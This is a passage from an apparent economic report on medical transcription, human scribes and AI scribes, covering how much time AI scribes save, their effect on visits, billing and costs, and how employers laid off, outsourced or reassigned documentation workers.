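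The radiologists in that comparison did not use templates, which insert standard passages in response to a short command. Templates would have saved time, at least for routine scans, so the practice's figures probably overstate the cost for an experienced user. Better software has presumably lowered that cost since.

Whether self-editing saves money depends on how much a radiologist's time is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a transcriptionist costs $4 a report and a radiologist's time costs $3 a minute. The software would then lose money if it added more than 80 seconds to each report, even before counting its own price. In *Speech recognition*, an article for radiologists, Weiss accepted that the technology might partly shift costs rather than reduce them, but considered faster reports a clear benefit.

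A hospital that pays for transcription but not for its doctors' extra minutes at the keyboard saves money through self-editing, even when this wastes the doctors' expensive time. In a private practice, the radiologists who lose the time also own the business, so they notice the loss.

### Speech recognition, offshoring or electronic records?

While transcription companies were adopting speech recognition, the US government began paying hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. It spent around $30 billion on this under the HITECH Act of 2009, according to Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2020). Fewer than 10 percent of hospitals used electronic records before the act, and by 2014, 97 percent of those reporting had a certified system. The increase was large, though the two figures may not measure the same thing, since a hospital can own a system that its doctors barely use.

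Electronic records reduced transcription directly, because physicians could choose a diagnosis from a menu or type a few sentences instead of dictating. Some buyers wanted that reduction. In a case study in AHDI's *EHR Readiness Tool Kit*, a medical practice that began planning its system in 2006 expected lower transcription and records costs to provide much of the return on its investment.

The timing of the job losses fits this explanation well. Transcription employment fell only slightly between 2006 and 2010, when speech recognition was already on the market, and then dropped by 40 percent by 2016, while electronic records spread. But hospitals were also expanding their use of speech recognition in those years, so the timing doesn't show how much of the drop was due to electronic records and how much to front-end speech recognition.

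Kivi's figures allow a rough estimate of how many jobs back-end speech recognition could have removed. He says that most national transcription companies used it for at least 85 percent of their work by 2018. An editor handled about 1.33 to 1.6 times as many lines an hour as a typist. For a fixed amount of dictation, with k as the ratio of editing speed to typing speed:

labour needed = 0.15 + 0.85 / k

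The result is between 68 and 79 percent of the original labour, which would leave roughly 67,000 to 77,000 of the 98,000 transcriptionists in 2006. The actual number was 57,400 in 2016 and 42,000 in 2025.

The estimate overstates how much of the decline back-end speech recognition can explain. It assumes that every hospital and doctor's office used the software as much as the big companies did, and that nobody was editing drafts in 2006. It also leaves out the growth in medical care, which would have created more dictation. So a good part of the decline must have come from sending dictation abroad or from clinicians dictating less.

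Offshoring is the hardest cause to measure. American transcription companies employed about as many transcriptionists in 2025 as in 2008, even though hospitals had shed most of theirs. If hospitals had simply moved the work to these companies, employment there should have risen. The lost work could have gone to India, to software or to doctors, and the American job count would look the same in each case. The count may also miss self-employed home workers, which would weaken the comparison.

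Researchers might find better evidence by comparing hospitals or departments. Some hospitals were not eligible for the HITECH payments, and *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* describes research showing that adoption rose much more slowly among them. A difference-in-differences comparison of transcription staff at eligible and ineligible hospitals could isolate the effect of electronic records. To study speech recognition, researchers could check whether radiology departments, which adopted it early, lost their transcriptionists before other departments did. To study offshoring, they could compare hospitals that kept their dictation in the country with similar ones that sent it abroad.

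Bronsoler and colleagues found little econometric work on how health information technology affects labour, and what they found suggested no substantial harm to employment or earnings. Transcription could still have collapsed, because transcriptionists are a tiny part of the health workforce. MIT News reports that medical clerical workers fell from 16 to 13 percent of that workforce after 1990, probably because of automation, but the figure covers far more than transcription.

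People in the trade disagreed about the main cause. Kivi told Eramo in 2012 that electronic records were leaving transcriptionists with less dictation. Jay Vance, then president-elect of AHDI, told Schaeffer that outsourcing had a huge impact but that technology and general cost-cutting had probably mattered more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' current explanation of the decline does not mention offshoring.

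It may be impossible to say how much each cause contributed, because they reinforced one another. Eramo reports a complaint that companies had Americans edit drafts until the software learned a doctor's voice, then sent the work to cheaper editors abroad. Speech recognition made that offshoring easier. Similarly, a clinic that installed electronic records with front-end dictation needed both the records system and the dictation software to do without its transcriptionist. Still, the steep fall after 2010 makes it hard to believe that electronic records played only a minor part.

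### The typing moved to the clinic

David called speech recognition and electronic records "labor-shifting technology" because they moved work from transcriptionists to clinicians. When he pointed out the resulting mistakes to doctors, they typically replied that the records were good enough.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, the average recording contained 507 words and lasted 5 minutes 46 seconds. A physician who typed the same note at 40 words a minute would need almost 13 minutes, which adds up to more than an hour of extra work over ten such notes a day. The real increase was probably smaller, because physicians who typed their own notes presumably wrote less, copied old text or used templates.

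Surveys of physicians' working time show a heavy load of desk work but don't measure transcription separately. *Influence of Scribes on Patient-Physician Communication in Primary Care Encounters* cites an estimate that primary care physicians spent nearly six hours a day in the electronic record, including 157 minutes on clerical tasks. A study reported by Healthcare Dive found that doctors spent 3.17 hours a day on desktop work and 3.08 hours with patients. The hours of record and desktop work include messages, prescriptions and billing, which transcriptionists would not have handled. American billing rules also encouraged very long notes, so electronic records may have increased the total amount of writing as well as shifting it to physicians.

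Typing did not necessarily make notes less accurate. In earlier research, Zhou's team found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes, almost the same rate as in dictated notes that a transcriptionist had edited. Front-end dictation did worse in an Australian study cited by Zhou and colleagues, in which emergency clinicians took 18 percent longer to document with speech recognition than with a keyboard and mouse, and made 4.3 times as many errors. For those clinicians, the main effect of removing the transcriptionist was that documentation took more of their time, and speech recognition did not reduce it.

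Glenn found in *Labor Markets and Technological Change* that hospitalists (physicians who specialise in treating hospital patients) became more likely to leave clinical work or move to an office setting after their hospitals adopted electronic records. Her estimates include the effects of everything the new systems changed, so typing is only one possible reason for these moves.

### The rise of the human scribe

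Medical scribes existed before electronic records. Nurses worked as scribes in 1975, and emergency departments were early users. The occupation grew rapidly only after 2009, when physicians who disliked entering data began paying scribes to do it.

Estimates of the number of medical scribes come mainly from the companies that supplied them. KFF Health News' *Jobs For Medical Scribes Are Rising Rapidly But Standards Lag* reported in 2015 that ScribeAmerica, the largest supplier, put the number at 15,000 and expected 100,000 by 2020. In 2020, KFF Health News' *To Free Doctors From Computers, Far-Flung Scribes Are Now Taking Notes* estimated 100,000 for that year. *The future of medical scribes documenting in the electronic health record* (Corby, Whittaker and colleagues, 2021) also used a figure of nearly 100,000. This figure appears to repeat the 2015 forecast rather than come from a new count.

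ScribeAmerica's own payroll suggests a lower number. The company employed 10,000 scribes in 2015, two-thirds of its estimate for the whole country, and 26,000 in 2020. If its market share stayed the same, the country had about 39,000 scribes in 2020, or 52,000 based on another industry estimate of 20,000 scribes in 2015. The total could have been higher if many hospitals had begun hiring their own. Even 39,000 would be close to the number of transcription jobs that disappeared between 2006 and 2016.

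But the new jobs mostly suited different people. Transcriptionists tended to be older women who worked at home, often with decades of experience. Scribes were typically students or recent graduates who hoped to become doctors or other health professionals and wanted to watch physicians at work. ScribeAmerica gave its scribes two weeks of training and a week of close supervision. Under the HITECH Act, unlicensed scribes could not place orders for drugs or X-rays, so physicians still had to enter those orders themselves.

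Scribes' pay was low. Fortune (2015) quoted an industry estimate of $8 to $20 an hour, and one participant at an expert conference that Corby and colleagues organised said the model was "built on unlivable wages". Low pay predictably led to high turnover, especially among scribes waiting to start medical school. Physicians typically paid $12 to $25 an hour for the service in 2020, and *Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)* puts the full cost of a scribe at about $50,000 a year plus $6,317 for training. Insurers did not pay separately for a scribe's work, so a physician usually had to see more patients to cover the cost.

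ScribeAmerica said that a physician with a scribe could see five to eight more patients a day and that a primary care practice could earn an extra $105,000 a year. *Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)* summarises an independent systematic review that found a smaller gain in emergency departments, where doctors with scribes saw 0.17 more patients an hour, or about 1.4 in an eight-hour shift. An emergency doctor can't fill a quiet hour with appointments, so the gain in an ordinary clinic might be larger, but the company's claim still deserves suspicion.

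Scribing soon began to move abroad, as transcription had. Remote scribes in India listened to American appointments through a tablet or watched through a camera on the doctor's glasses. They earned around $500 a month, while scribes in the United States earned about $2,500. In 2020 most of ScribeAmerica's scribes still worked in person, although its remote business had tripled since the start of the pandemic.

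Critics regarded scribes as a workaround for badly designed software. If the records became easier to use, physicians might not need scribes. At Corby and colleagues' April 2019 conference, one expert expected another threat to scribes from speech recognition and AI that could produce "a skeleton of the note" for a person to complete.

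## Do AI scribes save enough time to change how clinics are staffed?

AI scribes usually save clinicians between a few minutes and half an hour a day. That is rarely enough time to see many more patients, and it gives clinics little reason to employ fewer nurses or receptionists. But the software costs much less than a human scribe, so clinics can replace scribes with it even where a person would save the doctor more time.

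### How quickly clinics adopted AI scribes

Polls by the Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), a professional body for practice managers, found that 83 percent of American medical groups used AI in at least some patient visits in August 2026, up from 71 percent a year earlier. The share using it in more than a quarter of visits rose from 24 to 45 percent (Harrop, 2026). The latest poll had 189 responses and asked about any use of AI in visits, not just scribes.

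A group counts as a user even if only one of its doctors has tried the software, so the share of individual doctors is lower. Harrop (2026) reports that in surveys by Doximity, a professional network for physicians, use of AI scribes rose from 20 percent in early 2025 to 29 percent in early 2026. Use is higher at some large academic systems. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 70 percent of physicians use an AI scribe, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026).

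Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) describes AI scribes as spreading through American healthcare faster than any other technology in recent memory that regulators did not require. Electronic health records, by comparison, needed around $30 billion in subsidies.

Many doctors with access to AI scribes use them only occasionally. In the hospital network Aslim and colleagues studied, 56 percent of physicians created an AI note within a month of getting access, and nearly all did within fourteen months. But they averaged only 29 AI notes a month and kept 29 percent of the drafts. They left 80 to 90 percent of the text unchanged, counting only the drafts they kept.

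### Two randomised trials

The best evidence on whether AI scribes save time comes from two randomised trials that *NEJM AI* published in December 2025. Random assignment deals with the problem that doctors who volunteer for new software may differ from those who don't, for example by being further behind with their notes.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and co-authors at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no AI scribe. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on each note by 9.5 percent compared with the group that had no AI scribe. DAX reduced it by 1.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

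Physicians using Nabla, an AI scribe, cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians without an AI scribe also became 18 seconds faster, according to HealthDay, so the software saved about 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits.

However, the physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of their visits. If it did not affect the time spent on other visits, it saved about 78 seconds in each visit where they used it. At that rate, a doctor who used it for all 20 visits in a day would save 26 minutes. That estimate is probably too high, because physicians presumably chose the visits where they expected Nabla to work well.

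The other trial covered 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe giving them all Abridge, the product in Aslim and colleagues' study, in three randomly assigned waves. Clinicians still waiting for the software served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a reduction in documentation time of 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, a day. Without the most extreme readings, the reduction was 20 minutes.

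The clinicians in Wisconsin typically used the software for 71 percent of their notes, which helps explain why they saved more time than those at UCLA. They had agreed in advance to use it, and those with human scribes had to be willing to give them up. Before the trial, 83 percent typed at least some of their notes and only 18 percent used scribes. The 20-minute saving is therefore mostly in comparison with doctors doing their own documentation, not with using a human scribe.

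Neither trial listed the number of patient visits as an outcome. An editorial in the same journal concluded that AI scribes were "not productivity tools yet". Harrop's article on the earlier poll reports an estimated saving of 7 to 22 minutes a day, with a warning that some estimates might be too high because they relied on activity logs from the record system.

### Larger studies that count visits

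*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *JAMA*, April 2026) covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. It uses a difference-in-differences design to compare the 1,809 who received an AI scribe with those who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the software reduced documentation time by 16 minutes and total time in the electronic record by 13 minutes.

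Clinicians with an AI scribe also saw 0.49 more patients a week than they otherwise would have, an increase of 1.7 percent. This difference reflects a smaller decline in visits, which fell in both groups. The unadjusted weekly average went from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians who got the software and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others.

At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have the software. Only 32 percent of those who chose it used it in at least half of their visits. These heavy users saved 27 minutes of documentation and saw one more patient a week. Other clinicians might not save as much by using it more, because the heavy users may be the people it suits best.

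*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,565 physicians at UCSF, one of the five systems. Each week, those with an AI scribe saw 0.80 more patients and billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs), the points American insurers use to price medical services.

Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect. The network they studied gave 1,868 physicians access at different times between May 2024 and November 2025, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Physicians did not know in advance when they would get access, so they probably did not change their schedules in anticipation. After getting access, they saw five or six more patients a month and billed 35 more work RVUs, which measure only the physician's own work. They also spent much less time writing notes, although the text does not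 give the reduction in minutes.

| Study | Physicians or clinicians | Documentation time saved | Extra visits a week | Extra billing a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 238 | 23 seconds a note with Nabla | No figure | No figure |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 | 20–22 minutes a day | No figure | No figure |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 8,581 | 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours | 0.5 | $167 |
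| Holmgren and colleagues | 1,565 | No figure | 0.8 | About 8 RVUs |
| Aslim and colleagues | 1,868 | No figure in minutes | About 1.3 | 35 work RVUs |

### Why one study finds so much more output

Aslim and colleagues say that the AI scribe raised physicians' output by about 20 percent, but the increase they report, 35 work RVUs, is 15 percent of the previous monthly average of 226.8. Even a 15 percent increase is hard to explain by saved time, because the 20 minutes that physicians in Wisconsin saved with the same product is only 4 percent of an eight-hour day.

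The additional patients don't account for the whole increase either. Aslim and colleagues put a short, simple visit at 1.30 work RVUs and a long, complex one at 2.80. If a physician saw six more complex patients a month and also billed three existing visits as complex instead of simple, that would add about 21 work RVUs, leaving 14 unexplained. Some of the remainder could come from procedures or from new patients, whose first visits usually have a higher value.

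How little physicians used the software is another reason for doubt. They averaged 29 AI notes a month, so a gain of 35 work RVUs means 1.2 per note, nearly the value of an additional short visit. Perhaps the network expanded its clinics while introducing the software. Output did not start to rise before physicians got access, which is evidence against an existing upward trend but doesn't rule out other changes that managers made at the same time.

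Abridge supplied the usage data and gave the researchers administrative support, and their paper opens with a quotation from the company's chief executive. The company had an interest in the results, though none of this shows that it influenced them. The Wisconsin trial received no money from Abridge and bought its licences as an ordinary customer. Rotenstein is an adviser to the documentation company Augmedix, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, though her results were not very favourable to the industry.

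The studies agree more closely on visits than on billing. Aslim and colleagues estimate 1.3 additional patients a week, less than three times Rotenstein and colleagues' estimate. Aslim and colleagues' billing estimate is more than four times the one from UCSF, and the true gap is probably wider, because total RVUs normally cover a practice's running costs as well as the physician's work.

### Do fuller notes lead to higher bills?

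American insurers grade most office visits from level 1 to level 5 and pay more for more complex ones. The note has to justify the level. Suppose a patient comes in about her knee and also discusses her diabetes and a change to her blood pressure tablets. A tired doctor may write up only the knee and bill a lower level. If an AI scribe includes all three, the note can justify a higher bill for the same visit.

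Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that the average number of diagnoses per note at Texas Oncology, a cancer care provider, rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with AI scribes. They point out that such increases often reflect real conditions that doctors used to leave out. In Wisconsin, professional coders rated how well diagnosis codes matched the notes, giving AI-drafted notes an average of 6.87 out of 10 and notes written by people 5.94.

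The UCSF results suggest that higher billing per visit matters at least as much as additional visits. Each visit brought in 0.04 more RVUs. UCSF's estimate of a 2.8 percent increase in visits implies a total of about 29 visits a week, so the higher billing would add about 1.2 RVUs a week, or roughly two-thirds of the weekly gain. This calculation is rough because Holmgren and colleagues used different sets of visits for the two estimates.

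Aslim and colleagues argue that the higher levels reflect care that physicians actually delivered. They may be right, but billing more accurately for the same care doesn't raise productivity in the usual sense, because the doctor spends just as long with the patient and the clinic has no more capacity than before.

The additional revenue may not last, either. In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically paying many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported them. Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in rejected claims at UCSF, but their data ended six months before Cigna's change. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to respond with more audits and lower basic rates, which would also hurt clinics that never bought the software.

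### Where the saved minutes go

At Rotenstein and colleagues' rate, a clinician with 24 hours of appointments a week would save 48 minutes of documentation, enough for two 20-minute appointments. In practice, clinicians saw only about half a patient more a week. None of the five systems required them to see more patients, and saving a minute after each visit doesn't open a slot for another appointment.

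Primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes for every eight scheduled hours, more than clinicians in other specialties, but had no detectable increase in visits. Total time in the electronic record fell by less than documentation time did, so some of the saved time went to other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians were answering messages, dealing with test results or checking notes.

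Evidence that AI scribes reduce doctors' evening work is mixed. Rotenstein and colleagues found no significant change overall. In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann found that work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes a day when they excluded outliers, but that could be chance. AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI* reports that after-hours documentation at one health system declined steadily after an initial delay, possibly because clinicians at first spent evenings checking the drafts.

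Doctors seem to feel better when they use AI scribes. In Wisconsin, the share of doctors with high work exhaustion was 56 percent without the software and 35 percent with it. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, told Medical Economics that the tools don't save much time, but that doctors spend some of what they save on real contact with patients. These benefits are a good reason to buy an AI scribe and may keep some doctors from quitting, but they don't reduce the number of people a clinic needs.

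Practice managers have similar impressions. In MGMA's May 2026 poll, 46 percent said new AI tools had made their clinicians more productive in the previous two years, while 27 percent saw no gain. Some managers said AI had cut documentation time and burnout without leading to more visits.

When MGMA asked managers whose groups used AI about staff workload in August 2025, 39 percent said AI had reduced it and 44 percent said it had not, according to Harrop (2025). A year later, 29 percent of replies mentioned a reduction and 37 percent mentioned work shifting to other tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because most managers in 2026 wrote their own answers, which MGMA then sorted into categories. Still, neither result suggests a large drop in support work, and software that writes the doctor's notes doesn't reduce the number of patients a receptionist has to check in.

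### What a human scribe and an AI scribe cost

The case for replacing human scribes is mainly about price. The table shows the yearly cost of documentation help for one clinician. *Interfacing With the Electronic Health Record (EHR)* provides the price for an in-person scribe, and Medical Economics provides the AI prices.

| Type of help | Cost per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| In-person scribe | $50,000, plus $6,317 for training |
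| Virtual (remote) scribe in Wisconsin | About $20,500 |
| AI scribe that works inside the electronic record, at $500 a month | $6,000 |
| Mid-range AI scribe, at $100 a month | $1,200 |
| Basic app with a cap on notes, at $40 a month | $480 |

Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians with a virtual scribe at the University of Wisconsin's health system fell from 250 to 35 and that costs fell by $4.4 million. If that saving is annual, dividing it by the drop of 215 clinicians gives an estimated price of about $20,500 per clinician per year for a virtual scribe.

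A clinician who replaces a virtual scribe with a $500-a-month AI scribe saves $14,500 a year. If her time is worth $3 a minute and she works 220 days a year, the virtual scribe would have to save her 22 minutes a day more than the software does to justify the higher price. An in-person scribe would have to save her 67 minutes a day more than the software, before counting training. That would be hard for any scribe, although some clinicians with very long notes might save that much.

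Most doctors never had a scribe, so the software is an added expense for them. The visits and billing changes that Rotenstein and colleagues measured bring in about $2,000 a year at Medicare rates, and Holmgren and colleagues estimate $3,044. The software pays for itself only if it costs less than about $170 to $250 a month. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, which would raise that limit. Melissa Lucarelli, a family physician with a three-clinician practice in rural Wisconsin, received a quote of $500 a month per clinician and decided to wait.

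Health systems that already pay for many human scribes can more easily cover the cost of AI software. The Wisconsin system now has 556 clinicians using AI scribes. Even at $500 a month per clinician, the software would cost $3.3 million a year, less than the $4.4 million the system saved by dropping virtual scribes for 215 clinicians.

AI scribes may also get cheaper. Medical Economics reports that Epic, whose electronic record many hospitals use, announced its own AI documentation tool in February 2026, and that Doximity already gives one away. Lower prices would make human scribes even harder to justify on cost, but would not save doctors any more time.

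### Where a person still does better

Emergency departments may have one of the stronger cases for keeping human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, describes a human scribe programme at two academic emergency departments that cut documentation time by 36 percent. The AI scribes in Rotenstein and colleagues' study cut it by 10 percent, but they were used in outpatient clinics, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Emergency doctors often return to the same patient several times and talk to relatives, nurses and specialists in between. A human scribe can follow all of this and finish more of the note than an AI scribe can.

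Human help may also be worth paying for when a doctor is badly behind with notes. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, tried a hybrid service in which AI drafted the note and a virtual scribe reviewed it, finished it and put it into the record, leaving the doctor less to do than with software alone. After-hours work fell by nearly 42 percent, according to Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid Ambient Documentation Decreases After-Hours Work, Note Delays for Physicians*. The result covers primary care clinicians over 50 days in 2024, according to I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025). The clinicians were not randomly assigned, so the improvement may partly reflect who joined.

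In surgical specialties, Rotenstein and colleagues found that AI scribes saved only 7 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, with no detectable reduction in total time spent in the record. One reason may be that the software records only audio. If a surgeon bends a patient's knee without describing what she finds, the draft can't include her findings, while a human scribe in the room can see the examination and ask about it.

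A randomised pilot at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, gives some support for using human scribes in these fields. In *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity*, scribes increased visits to orthopaedic clinics by 12.5 per full-time clinician. But the number of patients each clinician saw per day did not change, so even human scribes don't reliably lead clinicians to see more patients in a day.

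A person may also be better at catching omissions. Medical Economics describes a test of two AI scribes in simulated visits, in which 70 percent of the notes contained errors, most often missing details. Doctors find missing details hard to spot because they have to remember what the patient said. Human scribes also leave things out, but the test did not include them, so it doesn't show which kind of scribe misses more.

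## When employers automate, are workers laid off or moved to other roles?

Hospitals that outsourced or automated transcription often laid off their transcriptionists, although in many cases a contractor offered them jobs. Public translation services have mostly shrunk by not replacing people who left, while private companies have cut freelance work as well as staff. Medical practices that use AI scribes have tended to cut human scribes' shifts or stop replacing those who leave. It is unclear how common each outcome is, because official layoff counts don't record whether software was the reason.

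### Laid off by the hospital, hired by the contractor

In June 2013 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) laid off about 100 transcriptionists. Nuance, a speech recognition company that also sold transcription services, offered all of them jobs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UPMC to Cut 100 Transcriber Jobs*. Nuance had also worked with UPMC to develop voice recognition software, according to the Observer-Reporter's *UPMC workers offered jobs with vendor*. The software was meant to speed up the transcriptionists' work.

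Fletcher Allen Health Care in Vermont made a similar arrangement with Nuance, which was to offer jobs to all 35 of Fletcher Allen's transcriptionists and keep them working for the same physicians, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Fletcher Allen to outsource medical transcription service*. The transcriptionists already worked from home, so their daily routine may have changed little. They would also continue to work with voices they knew, an advantage transcriptionists often lost through outsourcing.

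A transfer like this is a layoff at the hospital and a hire at the contractor, so the number of transcription jobs in the country doesn't change at first. The contractor can later shrink its workforce or cut its rates without the hospital announcing anything. Marshfield Clinic in Wisconsin was open about this prospect. It planned to use the contractor M*Modal while it moved to voice recognition, and M*Modal would offer jobs to the clinic's transcriptionists, according to Hub City Times' *MCHS phasing out medical transcription department*.

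Official notices can also miss people who work from home. In Marshfield's case, the clinic told the state that it was eliminating 25 jobs, but this counted only the jobs based in Marshfield. The change affected 115 people, most of whom worked from home elsewhere in Wisconsin.

At the University of New Mexico Hospital, transcriptionists could move to the contractor, Nuance, only if they were 99 percent accurate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *University of New Mexico Hospital Lays Off 57*. The edited notes in Zhou and colleagues' study contained 0.4 errors per 100 words, so the average transcriptionist in that study would have passed if Nuance counted errors per word, though slower or less careful colleagues might not have.

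In Maine, the MaineGeneral health system outsourced its transcription and virtual scribe teams to AQuity in February 2023. Bangor Daily News (2023) reports that workers could apply for jobs at AQuity or elsewhere in MaineGeneral, though this did not guarantee them a job. Those who stayed until the last day would receive severance pay and a $5,000 bonus. The bonus presumably also helped MaineGeneral keep enough staff to type its dictation until the handover.

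The kind of software affected whether transcriptionists had another job to move to. Back-end systems need editors, which gives contractors a reason to hire a hospital's transcriptionists, while front-end systems leave the corrections to doctors. Lowell General Hospital in Massachusetts eliminated seven transcription posts and laid off six people when it introduced Nuance's Dragon software, which clinicians typically dictate into directly. The hospital named the software as a cause, according to *Massachusetts hospital lays off 6 transcriptionists* in Becker's Hospital Review. *First wave of layoffs for medical transcriptionists set to take place*, from the Canadian union CUPE, describes layoffs at The Ottawa Hospital after it adopted Dragon.

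### Buyouts and retraining

Mayo Clinic used both layoffs and buyouts. It began giving doctors in Rochester, Minnesota, access to voice recognition in 2009, according to the Star Tribune's *Mayo seeks smaller transcription workforce*. In November 2013, its network of smaller hospitals and clinics announced 82 layoffs in southeastern Minnesota and handed the work to a contractor, Amphion. MPR News' *Mayo Clinic cutting 82 jobs in SE Minn* (2013) quotes Mayo as saying new technologies would eventually reduce demand for transcription. The network had announced another 42 layoffs in southwestern Minnesota a month earlier, according to the Albert Lea Tribune's *Mayo Clinic Health System to lay off 82*.

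Mayo took a softer approach at its main campuses in Minnesota, Florida and Arizona. In spring 2018 it offered about 400 transcriptionists a choice between another job at the clinic and a payment to leave, and it avoided the words "layoff" and "job cuts", according to Twin Cities Business' *Mayo Clinic Offers Buyouts to 400 Medical Transcriptionists*. Healthcare Dive reports that Mayo was then moving to a new electronic health record that included voice transcription. In a statement published in KROC-AM News' *Mayo Clinic Seeks to Reduce Payroll for Transcriptionists*, Mayo said that new tools were reducing the need for transcription throughout American health care.

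Mayo told the Star Tribune that it was not threatening layoffs, but that it was too soon to say what would happen to people who didn't respond. A transcriptionist who expected her job to disappear had a good reason to take the money, so her departure would have been voluntary only in a narrow sense.

Retraining within a transcription department seems to work on a small scale. At TMC Healthcare, transcriptionists learned to audit documents, including notes that doctors had dictated with speech recognition. The trade magazine For The Record describes one full-time auditor and three other transcriptionists trained to audit radiology reports. The work is close to what they did before, and the error rates that Zhou and colleagues found suggest it is useful. But checking a sample of notes takes far fewer people than typing all of them, so auditing could not have provided enough jobs for a department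 as large as Mayo's.

### What medical practices do with their scribes

On June 2, 2026, MGMA (2026) asked medical groups whether they had used AI to change staff roles or staffing levels in the previous twelve months. Of 260 respondents, 68 percent said no, 26 percent (about 68 groups) said yes and 5 percent were unsure.

Most of the groups' changes affected scheduling, registration, billing and phone calls. The groups automated tasks, gave staff different work and left some posts unfilled. Several cut or reassigned staff, especially in billing and assistant roles. Others stopped replacing scribes who left, and some reported having fewer in-person scribes.

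MGMA concludes that AI helped these groups "run leaner without eliminating roles outright", which is generous given that the answers included cutting staff. The question also grouped rewriting a job description with dismissing someone, so the 26 percent is not a layoff rate. It counts groups rather than workers, and a group that never employed scribes could not have cut any. The poll is better evidence that most practices had not yet reorganised their staff than evidence of what happened to scribes.

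Employers can also reduce scribes' work without layoffs by cutting shifts. In the emergency department at U.Va. Health in Virginia, a schedule introduced on September 15, 2026 reduced or eliminated some shifts for undergraduate scribes, according to The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va. Health cuts scribe hours as AI documentation tools expand* (2026). Many physicians there said the programme's educational value would be hard for AI to replace. A hospital can also wind down such a programme quickly by recruiting fewer students, since student scribes usually leave when they graduate.

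Other emergency departments have kept their scribes. The University of Alabama at Birmingham said in July that it did so partly because its emergency department is noisy and conversations overlap (UAB, 2026). But replacing scribes with AI can save money. WVU Medicine in West Virginia calculated that it could buy AI licences for 13 doctors for the price of one scribe, according to The Dominion Post.

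The clearest case of reassignment comes from a medical group in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, whose 24 clinicians visit patients in 16 long-term care and assisted living facilities. Eric Gordon, the group's director of clinical operations, writes in *AI didn't cut our staff. It funded a new clinical service line* (Physicians Practice, 2026) that AI scribes freed its human scribes to work in a chronic care management programme. The former scribes, now clinical assistants, talk with residents and families, arrange specialist follow-ups and alert nurses to problems. The group can bill insurers for some of this work.

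Gordon says that there were no layoffs and that the highest-performing assistants brought in more than they cost to employ, though the rest may not have. He gives no headcount, pay or retention figures, and as the manager who planned the change, he is not a neutral source. Still, the explanation for why it worked is convincing. The scribes were already in the building and knew the patients, while the group's existing care coordinators worked by phone. A transcriptionist working from home would not have had that advantage.

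The hybrid service at Mass General Brigham, which covered 181 clinicians, reassigned workers in a more limited way. Its virtual scribes kept their jobs but did less of the writing, so their jobs would be at risk again if the software became able to do the remaining steps.

| Employer | Date | Number affected | What happened | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPMC | June 2013 | About 100 | Laid off; Nuance offered all of them jobs | UPMC and Nuance, in the Observer-Reporter |
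| Mayo Clinic Health System | Announced October and November 2013 | 124 | Laid off; Amphion took over the work of 82 | MPR News; Albert Lea Tribune |
| Mayo Clinic | Spring 2018 | About 400 | Choice of another job or a payment to leave | Mayo, in the Star Tribune |
| MaineGeneral | February 2023 | No figure | Outsourced; severance and a chance to apply for other jobs | Bangor Daily News |
| Fletcher Allen | Undated | 40, including 35 transcriptionists | Nuance to offer the 35 jobs on the same account | Vermont Business Magazine |
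| Marshfield Clinic | Undated | 115 | Department phased out; offers from M*Modal | The clinic, in Hub City Times |
| University of New Mexico Hospital | Undated | 57, perhaps not all transcriptionists | Laid off; Nuance jobs for accurate transcriptionists | Becker's Hospital Review |
| Lowell General | Undated | 7 posts | Six layoffs | The hospital, in Becker's Hospital Review |
| The Ottawa Hospital | Undated | No figure | Layoffs | The union, CUPE |
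| TMC Healthcare | Undated | At least 4 | Trained as auditors | A manager, in For The Record |
| Dallas-area group | By May 2026 | No figure | Scribes moved to care coordination | A manager, in Physicians Practice |
| U.Va. Health | September 2026 | Some student scribes | Fewer shifts | Scribes, in The Cavalier Daily |

### Canada's Translation Bureau

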